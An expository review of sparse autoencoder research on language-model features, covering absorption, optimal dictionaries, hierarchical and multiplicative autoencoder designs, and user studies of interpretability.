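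The saving depends on "dog" never occurring without "animal". If "dog" could occur alone, a dictionary with one latent for "animal" and one for the two combined could represent it only by subtracting "animal" from the combination. Latents can't be negative, so the reconstruction would fail on texts where "dog" occurred alone.

Training can also reach absorption gradually. If the "animal" latent's activity on dog texts drops by a tenth and the "dog" direction tilts slightly to compensate, the total falls from 2 to about 1.905. Each further step lowers the total a little more, until the "animal" latent no longer activates on dog texts.

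### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell generalises this argument to all dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. At an optimum, no small change to the latents can lower the loss, including a change that moves some activity from one latent to another. For two latents d and e, where e is sometimes off, this gives a condition on the angle between their directions:

r_e = (z_e − average of z_e) / average of z_e
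lowest r_e ≤ −cos(d, e) ≤ highest r_e, over the inputs where d is off

Here z_e is the activity of latent e, and r_e measures that activity relative to its average, so r_e is −1 when e is off, 0 at its average and positive above it. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. With more latents, the list of −cos values must be a weighted average of the lists of r values observed while d is off.

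For perpendicular directions, −cos is 0, so while one latent is off, the other must sometimes be at or below its average and sometimes at or above it. The pair "animal" and "dog" fails this test because "dog" is off whenever "animal" is off. r is then always −1 and the condition requires a cosine of 1, so the two latents would have to share a direction and so be a single latent. Optimal latents therefore never include one that is active only when another is.

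Correlated features can still meet the condition for staying separate. If "tall" and "long feet" are latents that are each on for half of people, and their correlation is 0.6, "tall" is still on for a fifth of the people with short feet. The r for "tall" therefore takes both values, −1 and 1, while "long feet" is off, which allows any angle between the two directions. The rare combinations keep the features separate despite the correlation, as in the earlier theorem on networks whose units can't go below zero. When Dorrell trained small dictionaries on artificial data, the dictionaries kept the features separate only where the condition predicted it.

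The condition also explains splitting. Latents for "dog", "cat" and "horse" are never on together, and mutually exclusive features like these satisfy the condition if each is off at least half the time. Absorption has a similar result, because the old "animal" latent now represents only animals without their own latent.

More latents lead to more splitting. When two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a single latent pointing straight at that input would need less total activation than the two combined. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can therefore give every input its own latent, although inputs that lie in the same direction from the dictionary's offset can share one.

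A related condition applies to features that have no latent. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" direction must lean towards "labrador", even if the two directions are very different, which is a form of hedging. But a missing feature that varies widely while the existing latents are off can be left out without distorting them.

Some apparent properties of networks may therefore be artifacts of the sparse autoencoder. If it has no "dog" latent nested inside an "animal" latent, that is not evidence that the network ignores the relationship between the two concepts. Researchers have also found pairs of latents in Gemma 2 that point in opposite directions and are active on 10% to 50% of inputs. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary splits a single quantity into such a pair when that quantity is active more than half the time, so the pair need not represent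 two concepts.

Dorrell checked the condition on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Some latents became nested on French and German text or computer code, which the autoencoder had not been trained on. For instance, a latent for French loan words was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was on. This suggests that the lack of nesting depends on the training data.

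But the theory describes an optimum that training may not reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* tested this with 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions, with some of the features nested in pairs. None of the 200 trained autoencoders recovered all the features, and none merged a pair as the theory predicts for the optimum. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the fraction of latents active was 10 to 28 times the fraction of true features active. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recoveries or merges. These autoencoders lacked common refinements, such as a way to revive unused latents, so the result may not apply to better designs.

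### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that autoencoders can reveal features that belong to the network. They assume that every vector a language model produces is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, which they call atoms:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each z is the strength of a feature in text x, and each a is that feature's direction. The directions must differ enough that the strengths can be worked out from the vector.

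Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that every combination of K features occurs, at varied strengths. No other dictionary can then describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active features per text, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K active features. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing words. Someone who has always seen a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both, but would then need a second word, meaning "without the pavement", to describe a tree on its own. Like the theory of optimal dictionaries, the argument depends on the features sometimes occurring apart.

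Real autoencoders are probably too small to hold every atom, so a second theorem covers dictionaries with m latents, where m is less than M. It applies when the dictionary allows K active latents and comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction. If p_i is the share of texts in which atom i is active, the dictionary approximately recovers that atom when

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. In other words, an autoencoder finds the common atoms first, and a larger one keeps them while adding rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, though. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number recovered is only guaranteed to grow with the square root of m. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more.

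This theorem requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. That excludes "dog" and "animal", since "dog" never occurs without "animal". A third theorem covers families of one broad feature and two narrow ones, where the broad feature is present whenever either narrow one is. In that case, a large enough dictionary has a latent for each of the three features that is active on nearly the same texts as the feature, although its direction may differ from the feature's true direction.

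### Tests on dictionaries of different sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. They capped the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty, and the cap rose from 32 in the smallest autoencoders to 128 in the largest.

In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger autoencoders. If broad latents always split as autoencoders grow, far fewer directions should have persisted.

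Sparse autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%, so similar data alone can't explain the overlap. But the overlap could still come from a bias common to all sparse autoencoders, since two trained with the same rule might distort the same features in the same way.

For broad and narrow features, Peng and colleagues used labelled sets of word beginnings, places and species. Detection was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, from the broadest category to the narrowest. The words starting with "a" show how a broad latent can disappear and return. These are the shares of words on which the best latent for "a" was active:

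| Number of latents | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, whose directions also contained some of "a", as absorption predicts. At 131,072 latents, the broad "a" latent worked again alongside all the narrow ones.

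The larger autoencoders may have recovered the broad latent because they had a higher cap on how many latents they could use at once, rather than because of their size. When the researchers gave the smaller autoencoders the same cap, the dip disappeared, so a medium-sized autoencoder can keep the broad latent if it can use enough latents at once.

### Do the two results conflict?

Dorrell predicts that an optimal dictionary won't contain nested latents, where one latent represents a narrower case of another. Peng and colleagues, however, found 114,762 such pairs in one autoencoder, including pairs among "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". Dorrell tested 14 million pairs in the GPT-2 autoencoder and found no nested ones, though the test should have found about 90 if they were as common there as in Peng's autoencoder. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the researchers defined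 a pair differently.

The training rules explain much of the disagreement. Under an L1 penalty, merging "animal" into "dog" always reduces the activity being penalized. A cap limits only the number of active latents, so merging helps only if it makes room for another latent needed to reconstruct the text. If the cap is loose enough, separate latents reconstruct the text just as well. The "a" words fit this explanation, since the broad latent failed under a tight cap and worked under a looser one.

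The two theories also treat feature strengths differently. In a text about a dog, we can rewrite the sum of the two features as

z_A a + z_D d = (z_A − s × z_D) a + z_D (d + s × a)

where a and d are the directions for "animal" and "dog", z_A and z_D are their strengths, and s is the amount of "animal" moved into "dog". If both strengths are always 1, setting s to 1 turns the "animal" latent off for every dog. But if "dog" sometimes has a strength of 2 while "animal" has a strength of 1, setting s to 1 would make the "animal" latent −1, which isn't allowed. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary enough to rule out such rewritings, so the broad latent must stay on.

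Under an L1 penalty, the incentive for absorption remains even when strengths vary. In any finite dataset, a small enough s reduces total activity while keeping every latent at or above zero. Further reductions are possible until the "animal" latent reaches zero on at least some dog texts, so absorption may be partial.

Anthropic's large autoencoders, trained with a sparsity penalty, contain clusters of latents with similar directions, such as several for places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues conclude that the penalty was too strong. But Dorrell's condition for pairs of latents doesn't include the size of the penalty, so a weaker penalty would reduce the reward for absorption without removing it. Training both kinds of autoencoder on the same activations and counting the nested pairs would test this.

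### When a mixed latent is the best code

A cap doesn't prevent hedging when there are too few latents. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe an autoencoder by three quantities. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity measures how far the latents mix concepts:

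P = average over latents of (1 − highest squared cosine with any true concept)

A latent that matches one concept scores 0, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5. Limiting P leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, so the best available rate for a given distortion cannot improve.

To find when mixing pays, Mencattini and colleagues work out a case with three concepts and two latents. Suppose the concepts are being tall, having long feet and wearing glasses. One dictionary has latents for long feet and glasses. Another keeps the glasses latent but replaces the one for long feet with a latent for tall people with long feet. The mixed dictionary has a lower error if

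p(tall and long feet) > p(long feet but not tall)

In the first table of heights and feet, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The dictionary without a height latent makes an error for every tall person, an average of 0.5. The mixed dictionary makes an error only when height and feet don't match, an average of 0.2.

Whether mixing two features in one latent helps a narrow autoencoder depends on how often the features occur together, not on how strongly they are correlated. If two independent features are each present 80% of the time, both are present in 64% of cases and the second appears alone in 16%, so mixing helps. Now suppose both are present in 4% of cases, the second appears alone in 5%, and the first never appears alone. Their correlation is about 0.65, but mixing doesn't help. So a narrow autoencoder could learn mixed latents even from a network whose features were fully independent.

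These results assume perpendicular concepts that are either present or absent. Mencattini and colleagues also checked common measures of interpretability against the theory, under which autoencoders with tighter limits on rate and distortion should be more mixed. On one set of autoencoders for Gemma, a score based on a language model's descriptions of the latents moved opposite to the expected direction in 89% of comparisons. The score may be a poor measure, or the trained autoencoders may not have been optimal, as the theory assumes.

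### Building hierarchy into the autoencoder

Broad features may be important to the network's predictions. *Features have life history* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) followed features through the training of two small Pythia models. In the smaller model, 43% of the features that were in the broadest quarter early in training survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those in the narrowest quarter. Removing 51 long-lasting broad features raised the model's prediction error by 0.90 nats, while removing 52 narrow ones hardly changed it. In the larger model, however, removing broad features that hadn't lasted did less damage than removing narrow ones, so breadth alone doesn't make a feature important.

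Several designs are meant to protect broad latents from absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder, introduced by Bart Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the input without the latents that come after it. If "animal" is in the smallest group and "dog" is not, that group must reconstruct dog texts without the "dog" latent. Turning "animal" off for dogs would then raise the reconstruction error, so training discourages it.

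In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give each broad latent its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 narrow latents. At most one of these narrow latents can be active at a time, and only when the broad latent is active. In Gemma 2-2B, a latent for marriage had narrower ones for divorce and engagement. The design reconstructed activations better than a standard autoencoder with as many latents as the design had broad ones, and it showed less absorption on a test using the first letters of words.

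Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. The number of latents in only one of the two lists, which can range from 0 to 16, averaged 8.4 for the hierarchical design and 9.8 for the standard one between English and French. The averages between French and Spanish were 5.7 and 7.2. The broad latents therefore depended somewhat less on the language. But the hierarchical design allows only two levels, and a text about a dog and a cat could activate at most one narrow latent under "animal".

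Activity patterns don't prove that two latents belong in a hierarchy. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found a latent for times of day and days of the week that was also weakly active on words such as "Republican", so a latent for political words was nested inside it even though their meanings are unrelated. Many specific latents were nested inside another latent that was active on 20% of the text and had no clear meaning.

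They therefore add a condition on the directions:

score = min(c · narrow, c · broad)

Here "narrow" and "broad" are the directions of the two latents, and c is the narrow concept's direction, learned by a classifier from examples. The score is high only if both latents' directions point towards c. "Dog" and "animal" should both help to reconstruct a text about a dog, while a latent for times of day does little to reconstruct "Republican".

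The Tree SAE assigns each narrow latent to a broad one, and the narrow latent can activate only when the broad one is active. As in the Matryoshka design, the broader levels must also reconstruct the input by themselves. During training, the method reassigns unused narrow latents to broad ones that need more of them.

On GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE found many more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or standard autoencoders did. Cao and colleagues designed it to meet these conditions, so the result mainly confirms that the training works. It did about as well as the Matryoshka design on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better. But it left more latents unused, and some of its pairs still failed the condition on directions.

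### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses an artificial substitute. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of all the features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, with narrow features below broader ones. A narrow feature can be active only when the broader one above it is active, and at most one of the features directly below the same broader one can be active at a time. The benchmark also adds weaker correlations between features.

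One experiment compared several kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents by measuring how well each latent detected its closest feature. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1. Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest, at about 0.88, although their reconstructions were relatively poor. Classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the input vectors contained enough information to detect these features much better than the autoencoders did.

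The matching pursuit design, which chooses its active latents one after another, had the best reconstructions but poor F1 scores. Making the features more correlated also improved reconstruction while slightly lowering F1. Choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction error alone could therefore lead to worse features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders and their training are at fault, because the data exactly follow the assumptions behind them. But the autoencoders have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, a condition under which Mencattini and colleagues also expect mixing to help. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a dictionary with enough latents for every feature would recover both the broad and the narrow ones. Training autoencoders with at least 16,384 latents on the same benchmark, once with an L1 penalty and once with a generous cap,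 could test this.

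## Features that combine into new meanings

A standard sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation by adding directions. This works for a broad feature and a narrow one, such as "animal" and "dog", because a dog is also an animal. It is less clear that addition works for "Starbucks". A text about the coffee chain might activate one latent for "star" and another for "coffee", but neither those latents nor their sum represents a company.

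*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary autoencoder has two poor options for representing "Starbucks". It can give the word its own latent, which hides any connection with coffee, or it can use the latents for "star" and "coffee", which would also describe a text that merely mentions both. The paper proposes representing "Starbucks" as an interaction between the two features instead.

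### Adding and multiplying

The sum of a set of vectors doesn't depend on how they are arranged. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which have the same sum of word vectors but different meanings. If the vector for cats is (1, 2) and the one for dogs is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in either order.

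Multiplication can preserve the order. Smolensky (1988), in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gives a vector to each element of a structure (a "filler") and to each position (a "role"). Every number in the filler is multiplied by every number in its role, which produces a table called a tensor product, and the tables for all the pairs are then added. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, and leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

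cats chase dogs: [1 3; 2 1]
dogs chase cats: [3 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the first table by the subject's vector gives (1, 2), or cats. The fillers can be recovered exactly as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are too many roles for that, they gradually blur together.

An additive code could also represent word order by using separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need a feature for every combination of word and position. A latent reserved for "Starbucks" has the same drawback on a smaller scale.

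McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks learn something like tensor products without being designed to. They trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, fitted a tensor-product formula to the networks' internal vectors, and then replaced those vectors with the formula's output. When the formula's roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the networks still got at least 97% of lists entirely right on average, in every combination of task and network design. A formula that ignored position did badly on these tasks but well on sorting the letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order.

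The formula also closely approximated the representations of seven language models. In one test, it worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject even though the researchers had fitted it only to sentences where "scientist" had other roles. This is evidence against the models using a separate feature for every combination of word and position. But the researchers chose the possible roles in advance, so the method doesn't discover them.

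### How PolySAE multiplies features

PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder, which relies on weighted sums of the activations, and changes the decoder to

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

In the first sum, as usual, each latent zᵢ adds its own direction aᵢ. The second adds a direction for each pair of active latents, scaled by their product, and the third does the same for triples. λ₂ and λ₃ are learned during training, and if both are zero, the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The triple term could represent size as height times width times thickness, which Beyazıt and colleagues' loss couldn't do.

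The GPT-2 Small version has 16,384 latents, which form about 134 million pairs. A separate direction for each pair would require about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead gives each latent a score uᵢᵣ on each of 64 shared interaction directions cᵣ, and combines the scores:

bᵢⱼ = Σ uᵢᵣ × uⱼᵣ × cᵣ, summed over r = 1 to 64

The sharing keeps the increase in parameters to about 3%. It also gives every pair a direction, even pairs that never occur together, and restricts these directions to a space of at most 64 dimensions.

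Unlike Smolensky's tables, the pair term doesn't depend on order, since "star" times "coffee" equals "coffee" times "star". So it can't represent who chases whom unless the latents already separate subjects from objects.

### A test with three directions

Suppose activations have three directions, for "star", "coffee" and "brand". The encoder has one latent for the first direction and one for the second, and the product of the two latents adds the third:

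| Text | True activation | Latents | Sum only | Sum plus product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article about stars | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A coffee recipe | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| News about Starbucks | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Drinking coffee under the stars | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The product helps with the third text because it adds "brand" only when both latents are active. An additive decoder could tilt the "star" and "coffee" directions towards "brand", but its reconstructions of the articles about stars and the coffee recipes would then contain some "brand" too.

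In the fourth text, however, the product wrongly adds "brand". The latents are the same as for the news about Starbucks, so any given decoder must produce the same output for both texts, however many products it uses. PolySAE therefore doesn't solve the problem of telling a compound from two features that merely occur together.

Training would produce a compromise. If a share p of the texts that activate both latents are about Starbucks, the best amount of "brand" to add is p, and the average squared error is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 if half of these texts are about Starbucks and 0.09 if 90% are.

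A real autoencoder might still separate the two texts. Its "star" latent could respond more strongly to Starbucks, or another latent, perhaps for companies, could be active only in the news story. In both cases the encoder would distinguish the texts before any multiplication. A latent for companies could also add the missing direction by itself.

### What the experiments measured

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and ordinary autoencoders on four language models, using three rules for choosing the active latents. They then tested how well a single latent could identify properties such as a text's language, its topic or the profession of the person it described. The first two columns of scores are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three rules. The last two add the reported gains from using five latents instead of one:

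| Language model | Ordinary, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Ordinary, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

The paper's main result is an average gain of about 8 points with one latent. With five latents, the gain falls to about 5.5 points, and it nearly disappears on Gemma, the largest of the four models.

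These tests used only the latents, not their products, so they are indirect evidence about interactions. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the product terms absorb variation due to context, which leaves each latent with a clearer meaning. The gain would then be real even if the products were hard to interpret.

Both kinds of autoencoder had about the same reconstruction error. The products therefore captured little that the ordinary autoencoders missed, possibly because the ordinary autoencoders already had separate latents for common compounds.

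To test whether the products only reflect which features occur together, the researchers compared the strength of each pair's interaction with the number of times both latents were active. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary autoencoder, the correlation between the same kind of count and the covariance of the two latents' activations was 0.82.

Covariance is calculated from the activations, so it rises when two latents are often active together. Interaction strength is calculated from the decoder's weights. In the three-direction example, the best weight depends on how often "star" and "coffee" together mean Starbucks, not on how often they occur together. The low correlation between covariance and interaction strength is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

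The pairs themselves provide more direct evidence. The product of "star" and "coffee" was strong at the word "Starbucks", where the ordinary autoencoder had a latent for companies such as Apple and Google. Other pairs combined "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically-modified", and "business" with "man" in "businessman". The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 pairs with noticeable interactions, using sentences in which both latents were active. It gave 8,550 pairs, or 12%, a score above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. The paper doesn't report a score for randomly chosen pairs that are active together, and some of those would probably seem to match too.

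### The steering test

Koromilas and colleagues then tried to make GPT-2 Small produce compounds. They chose 27 pairs from their examples and wrote 12 prompts for each, such as a request for the name of a controversial cross-border pipeline. They added both features' directions to the activations and checked how highly the model ranked the target word.

With PolySAE's directions, the target rose in the ranking for 230 of the 324 prompts and fell for 3. PolySAE's average improvement in the ranking was larger than the ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 pairs. For the pipeline prompt, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" produced "Keystone XL", while adding the ordinary autoencoder's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline".

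However, the researchers added aᵢ + aⱼ, the ordinary directions of the two features, and left out the product direction bᵢⱼ. The test therefore shows that PolySAE's individual directions are useful for steering, and that adding them can be enough to bring out a compound. It doesn't show whether the product directions affect the model. Researchers could test that by adding bᵢⱼ alone and comparing its effect with that of the product direction for an unrelated pair.

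Features that add up perfectly in a decoder can still strengthen or suppress one another in GPT-2's later layers, so a successful sum doesn't mean that the model combines features additively. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests this separately by removing or keeping different sets of features and comparing their joint effect on the model's output with the sum of their individual effects.

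### Multiplying activations instead of features

Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in the encoder. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is the product of two weighted sums of the activations:

zⱼ = (lⱼ · x) × (rⱼ · x)

The decoder reconstructs the table of all products xₐx_b instead of x itself. This table stays the same when every activation changes sign, so the method can't distinguish x from −x.

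Several of these latents can combine to describe a curved shape. For example, x₁² + x₂² is constant on any circle around the origin, so one combined latent can represent a circle like the one for the months. An ordinary autoencoder would spread that circle over many latents.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applied its method to a small Qwen 3.5 model. Reconstruction error was lower when each latent could combine several squared terms than when each used only one. One combined latent placed uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.

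Individual latents were less stable than the space they described. They agreed by 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, while the overall spaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. People who inspected two of these autoencoders might therefore find different features in the same activations. Dooms and colleagues also leave it to future work to test whether changing a latent has the expected effect on the language model.

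### Why limiting interactions can help

PolySAE and bilinear autoencoders add interactions to try to find better features. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) instead look for features by limiting interactions. Their principle is that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than separate concepts do. For example, a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front and back halves must move together for it to remain a car.

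They divide the latents into groups called slots, one for each concept. For a latent a in one slot and a latent b in another, they define how complex an interaction can be by how each pixel f responds:

| Interaction allowed between slots | Condition for every pixel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | (∂f/∂a) × (∂f/∂b) = 0 | No pixel depends on both a and b |
| First order | ∂²f/∂a∂b = 0 | f = a² + b² |
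| Second order | Every third derivative involving both a and b is 0 | f = a² + b² + ab |

The first two conditions match Matthes and colleagues' criteria D (no shared pixels) and H₂ (contributions that add). In the third row, the effect of b can also depend on a, but only through a simple product. The principle also requires that no slot can be split into two parts that interact as simply as separate slots do.

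Suppose a model puts the front of a car in one slot and the back in another. The two halves interact in a complex way, but the decoder allows only simple interactions between slots, so it can't draw the car correctly unless the whole car is in one slot. Brady and colleagues prove this for all three rows of the table, under some further conditions on the generator. The concepts don't have to be independent, but their possible combinations must form a suitably connected region. If the limit on interactions also holds for new combinations, a model that has separated the concepts can draw those combinations correctly.

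The researchers tested the idea on images of several objects, using a VAE whose decoder decides how much attention each pixel pays to each slot. They penalised the product of the attention paid to every two slots, which is zero when a pixel uses only one. The VAE's usual penalty limited how much information the latents could hold. These are averages over three runs, out of 100:

| Penalties used | Simple shapes: object match | Simple shapes: one slot per pixel | 3D scenes: object match | 3D scenes: one slot per pixel |
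|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Information only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both | 93.7 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The "object match" columns measure how well the slots correspond to the true objects, and the "one slot per pixel" columns measure how far each pixel depends on a single slot. Most of the improvement came from the information penalty. Adding the interaction penalty helped a little more, but using it alone made the results worse on the three-dimensional scenes. Brady and colleagues found that the information penalty can also reduce interactions, so the ablation doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two penalties.

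A more restrictive decoder, which draws each slot almost separately, scored 95.3 for one slot per pixel on the three-dimensional scenes but, unlike the model with both penalties, couldn't draw objects reflected in one another. Forbidding interactions altogether would therefore lose real effects such as reflections. The experiments covered only objects and didn't test new combinations or properties such as colour.

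The theory doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders. If every latent adds a fixed direction, any linear mixture of the latents does too, so limiting interactions can't identify the right latents. But PolySAE's results on GPT-2 Small also favour restricted interactions. Sharing a small number of interaction directions cut the decoder's parameters by 65% and lowered the F1 score only from 76.0 to 75.0. Requiring the latents' scores on different shared directions to be perpendicular then raised the F1 score to 77.9.

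## What people can understand and correct

The usual disentanglement scores compare latents with factors that researchers already know. They don't measure whether a person can work out what a latent does, or change it and get the intended result. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work comparing such scores with people's understanding, so they designed a test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*.

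### A test with sliders

A participant sees two pictures and a slider for each latent of a model, and has to move the sliders until the first picture matches the second. Participants have to experiment unless they understand the sliders, in which case they can set them one after another. For the artificial datasets, the pictures had to agree by 90%, and participants could skip a problem after 30 seconds.

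The main experiments used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Fifteen people worked with the familiar two-dimensional shapes, and another fifteen with curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. Each person tried three models: a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders were the true factors. Nobody knows the true factors of handwritten digits, so the researchers compared five learned models on those, with fifteen people for each. One was a β-TCVAE with extra training on digit labels, which had a separate control for choosing the digit. All the models below had five latents, and the last column adds up the difference from the target picture over the time spent:

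| Data | Model | Problems solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Total error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| Shapes | VAE | 51% | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| Shapes | True factors | 75% | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Curves | VAE | 63% | 4.1 | 59.6 |
| Curves | True factors | 83% | 4.0 | 52.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
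| Digits | VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |

People did much better when each slider controlled one factor. The gap on the digits may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of the seven problems. With ten latents, this rule and the other checks removed 58% of the people who tried the autoencoder but 12% of those who tried the labelled model.

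In a smaller study, participants described their thinking as they worked. One participant was confused that two of the VAE's sliders moved a shape diagonally. Diagonal movements are the sum and difference of horizontal and vertical ones, much as size and disproportion are the sum and difference of height and foot length. With the autoencoder, people often gave up trying to understand the sliders and moved them one at a time while watching the agreement score.

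Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test, in which people saw examples with low, medium and high values of one latent and then classified a new picture. On the curves, people scored 81% with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They could match pictures without understanding the latent, and some true factors made the questions hard. For instance, a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one. People who name latents by looking at their strongest examples may likewise not understand what the latents represent.

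The study supports separate latents over mixed ones, but it didn't test latents that are separate but dependent. The factors of the shapes and curves are independent by design, and the digits have no known factors to check against. A study to test these latents could use photographs of people and give one group of participants sliders for height and foot length, and another group sliders for size and disproportion. A third group could have the height and foot length sliders and a graph of how the two are related.

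The scoring would need care, because participants might finish sooner with size and disproportion even if they understood height and foot length better. If height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, size accounts for 90% of the variation among people. Setting the size slider correctly would therefore remove 90% of the average squared difference between two random people, while setting height would remove only 50%. Asking participants to lengthen someone's feet without changing the person's height would test a different skill, and would favour the height and foot length sliders.

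### Whose concepts?

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a representation is interpretable only to a particular person. A doctor can use the concept "intraepithelial", but most patients can't. People's concepts also need not be the factors that generated the data. Most people can recognise that an apple is red without knowing the biological processes that make it look ripe.

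Marconato and colleagues imagine a person who has a knob for each of their own concepts and can watch the model's latents. If turning the height knob moves one latent steadily in one direction, the person can name that latent "height". So each latent must respond to only one concept, which is disentanglement, and its average value must always rise or always fall as that concept increases. A disentangled representation can still be unreadable if it doesn't meet the second requirement, for example if a latent has the values 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9 for heights of 150, 160 and 170 centimetres.

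They also allow a model to mix concepts within a group, as long as the person can follow the conversion. For example, many people could read an object's position as a distance and an angle. By this standard, whether size and disproportion are readable depends on the reader.

A person's concepts may be dependent too. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a metal object's temperature and colour. Someone who knows that heat changes the colour expects the model's latents for temperature and colour to change together in the same way. Separate latents can do this without an arrow between them, because heating the metal changes its colour and the encoder registers both changes.

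If a person raises the temperature latent instead of heating the metal itself, the colour latent stays the same unless the model also represents the link from temperature to colour. Separate latents may therefore be enough for reading a description, but predicting the effects of a change also requires the relations between them. This part of the argument is mathematical, and Marconato and colleagues leave the question of which conversions people can follow to user studies.

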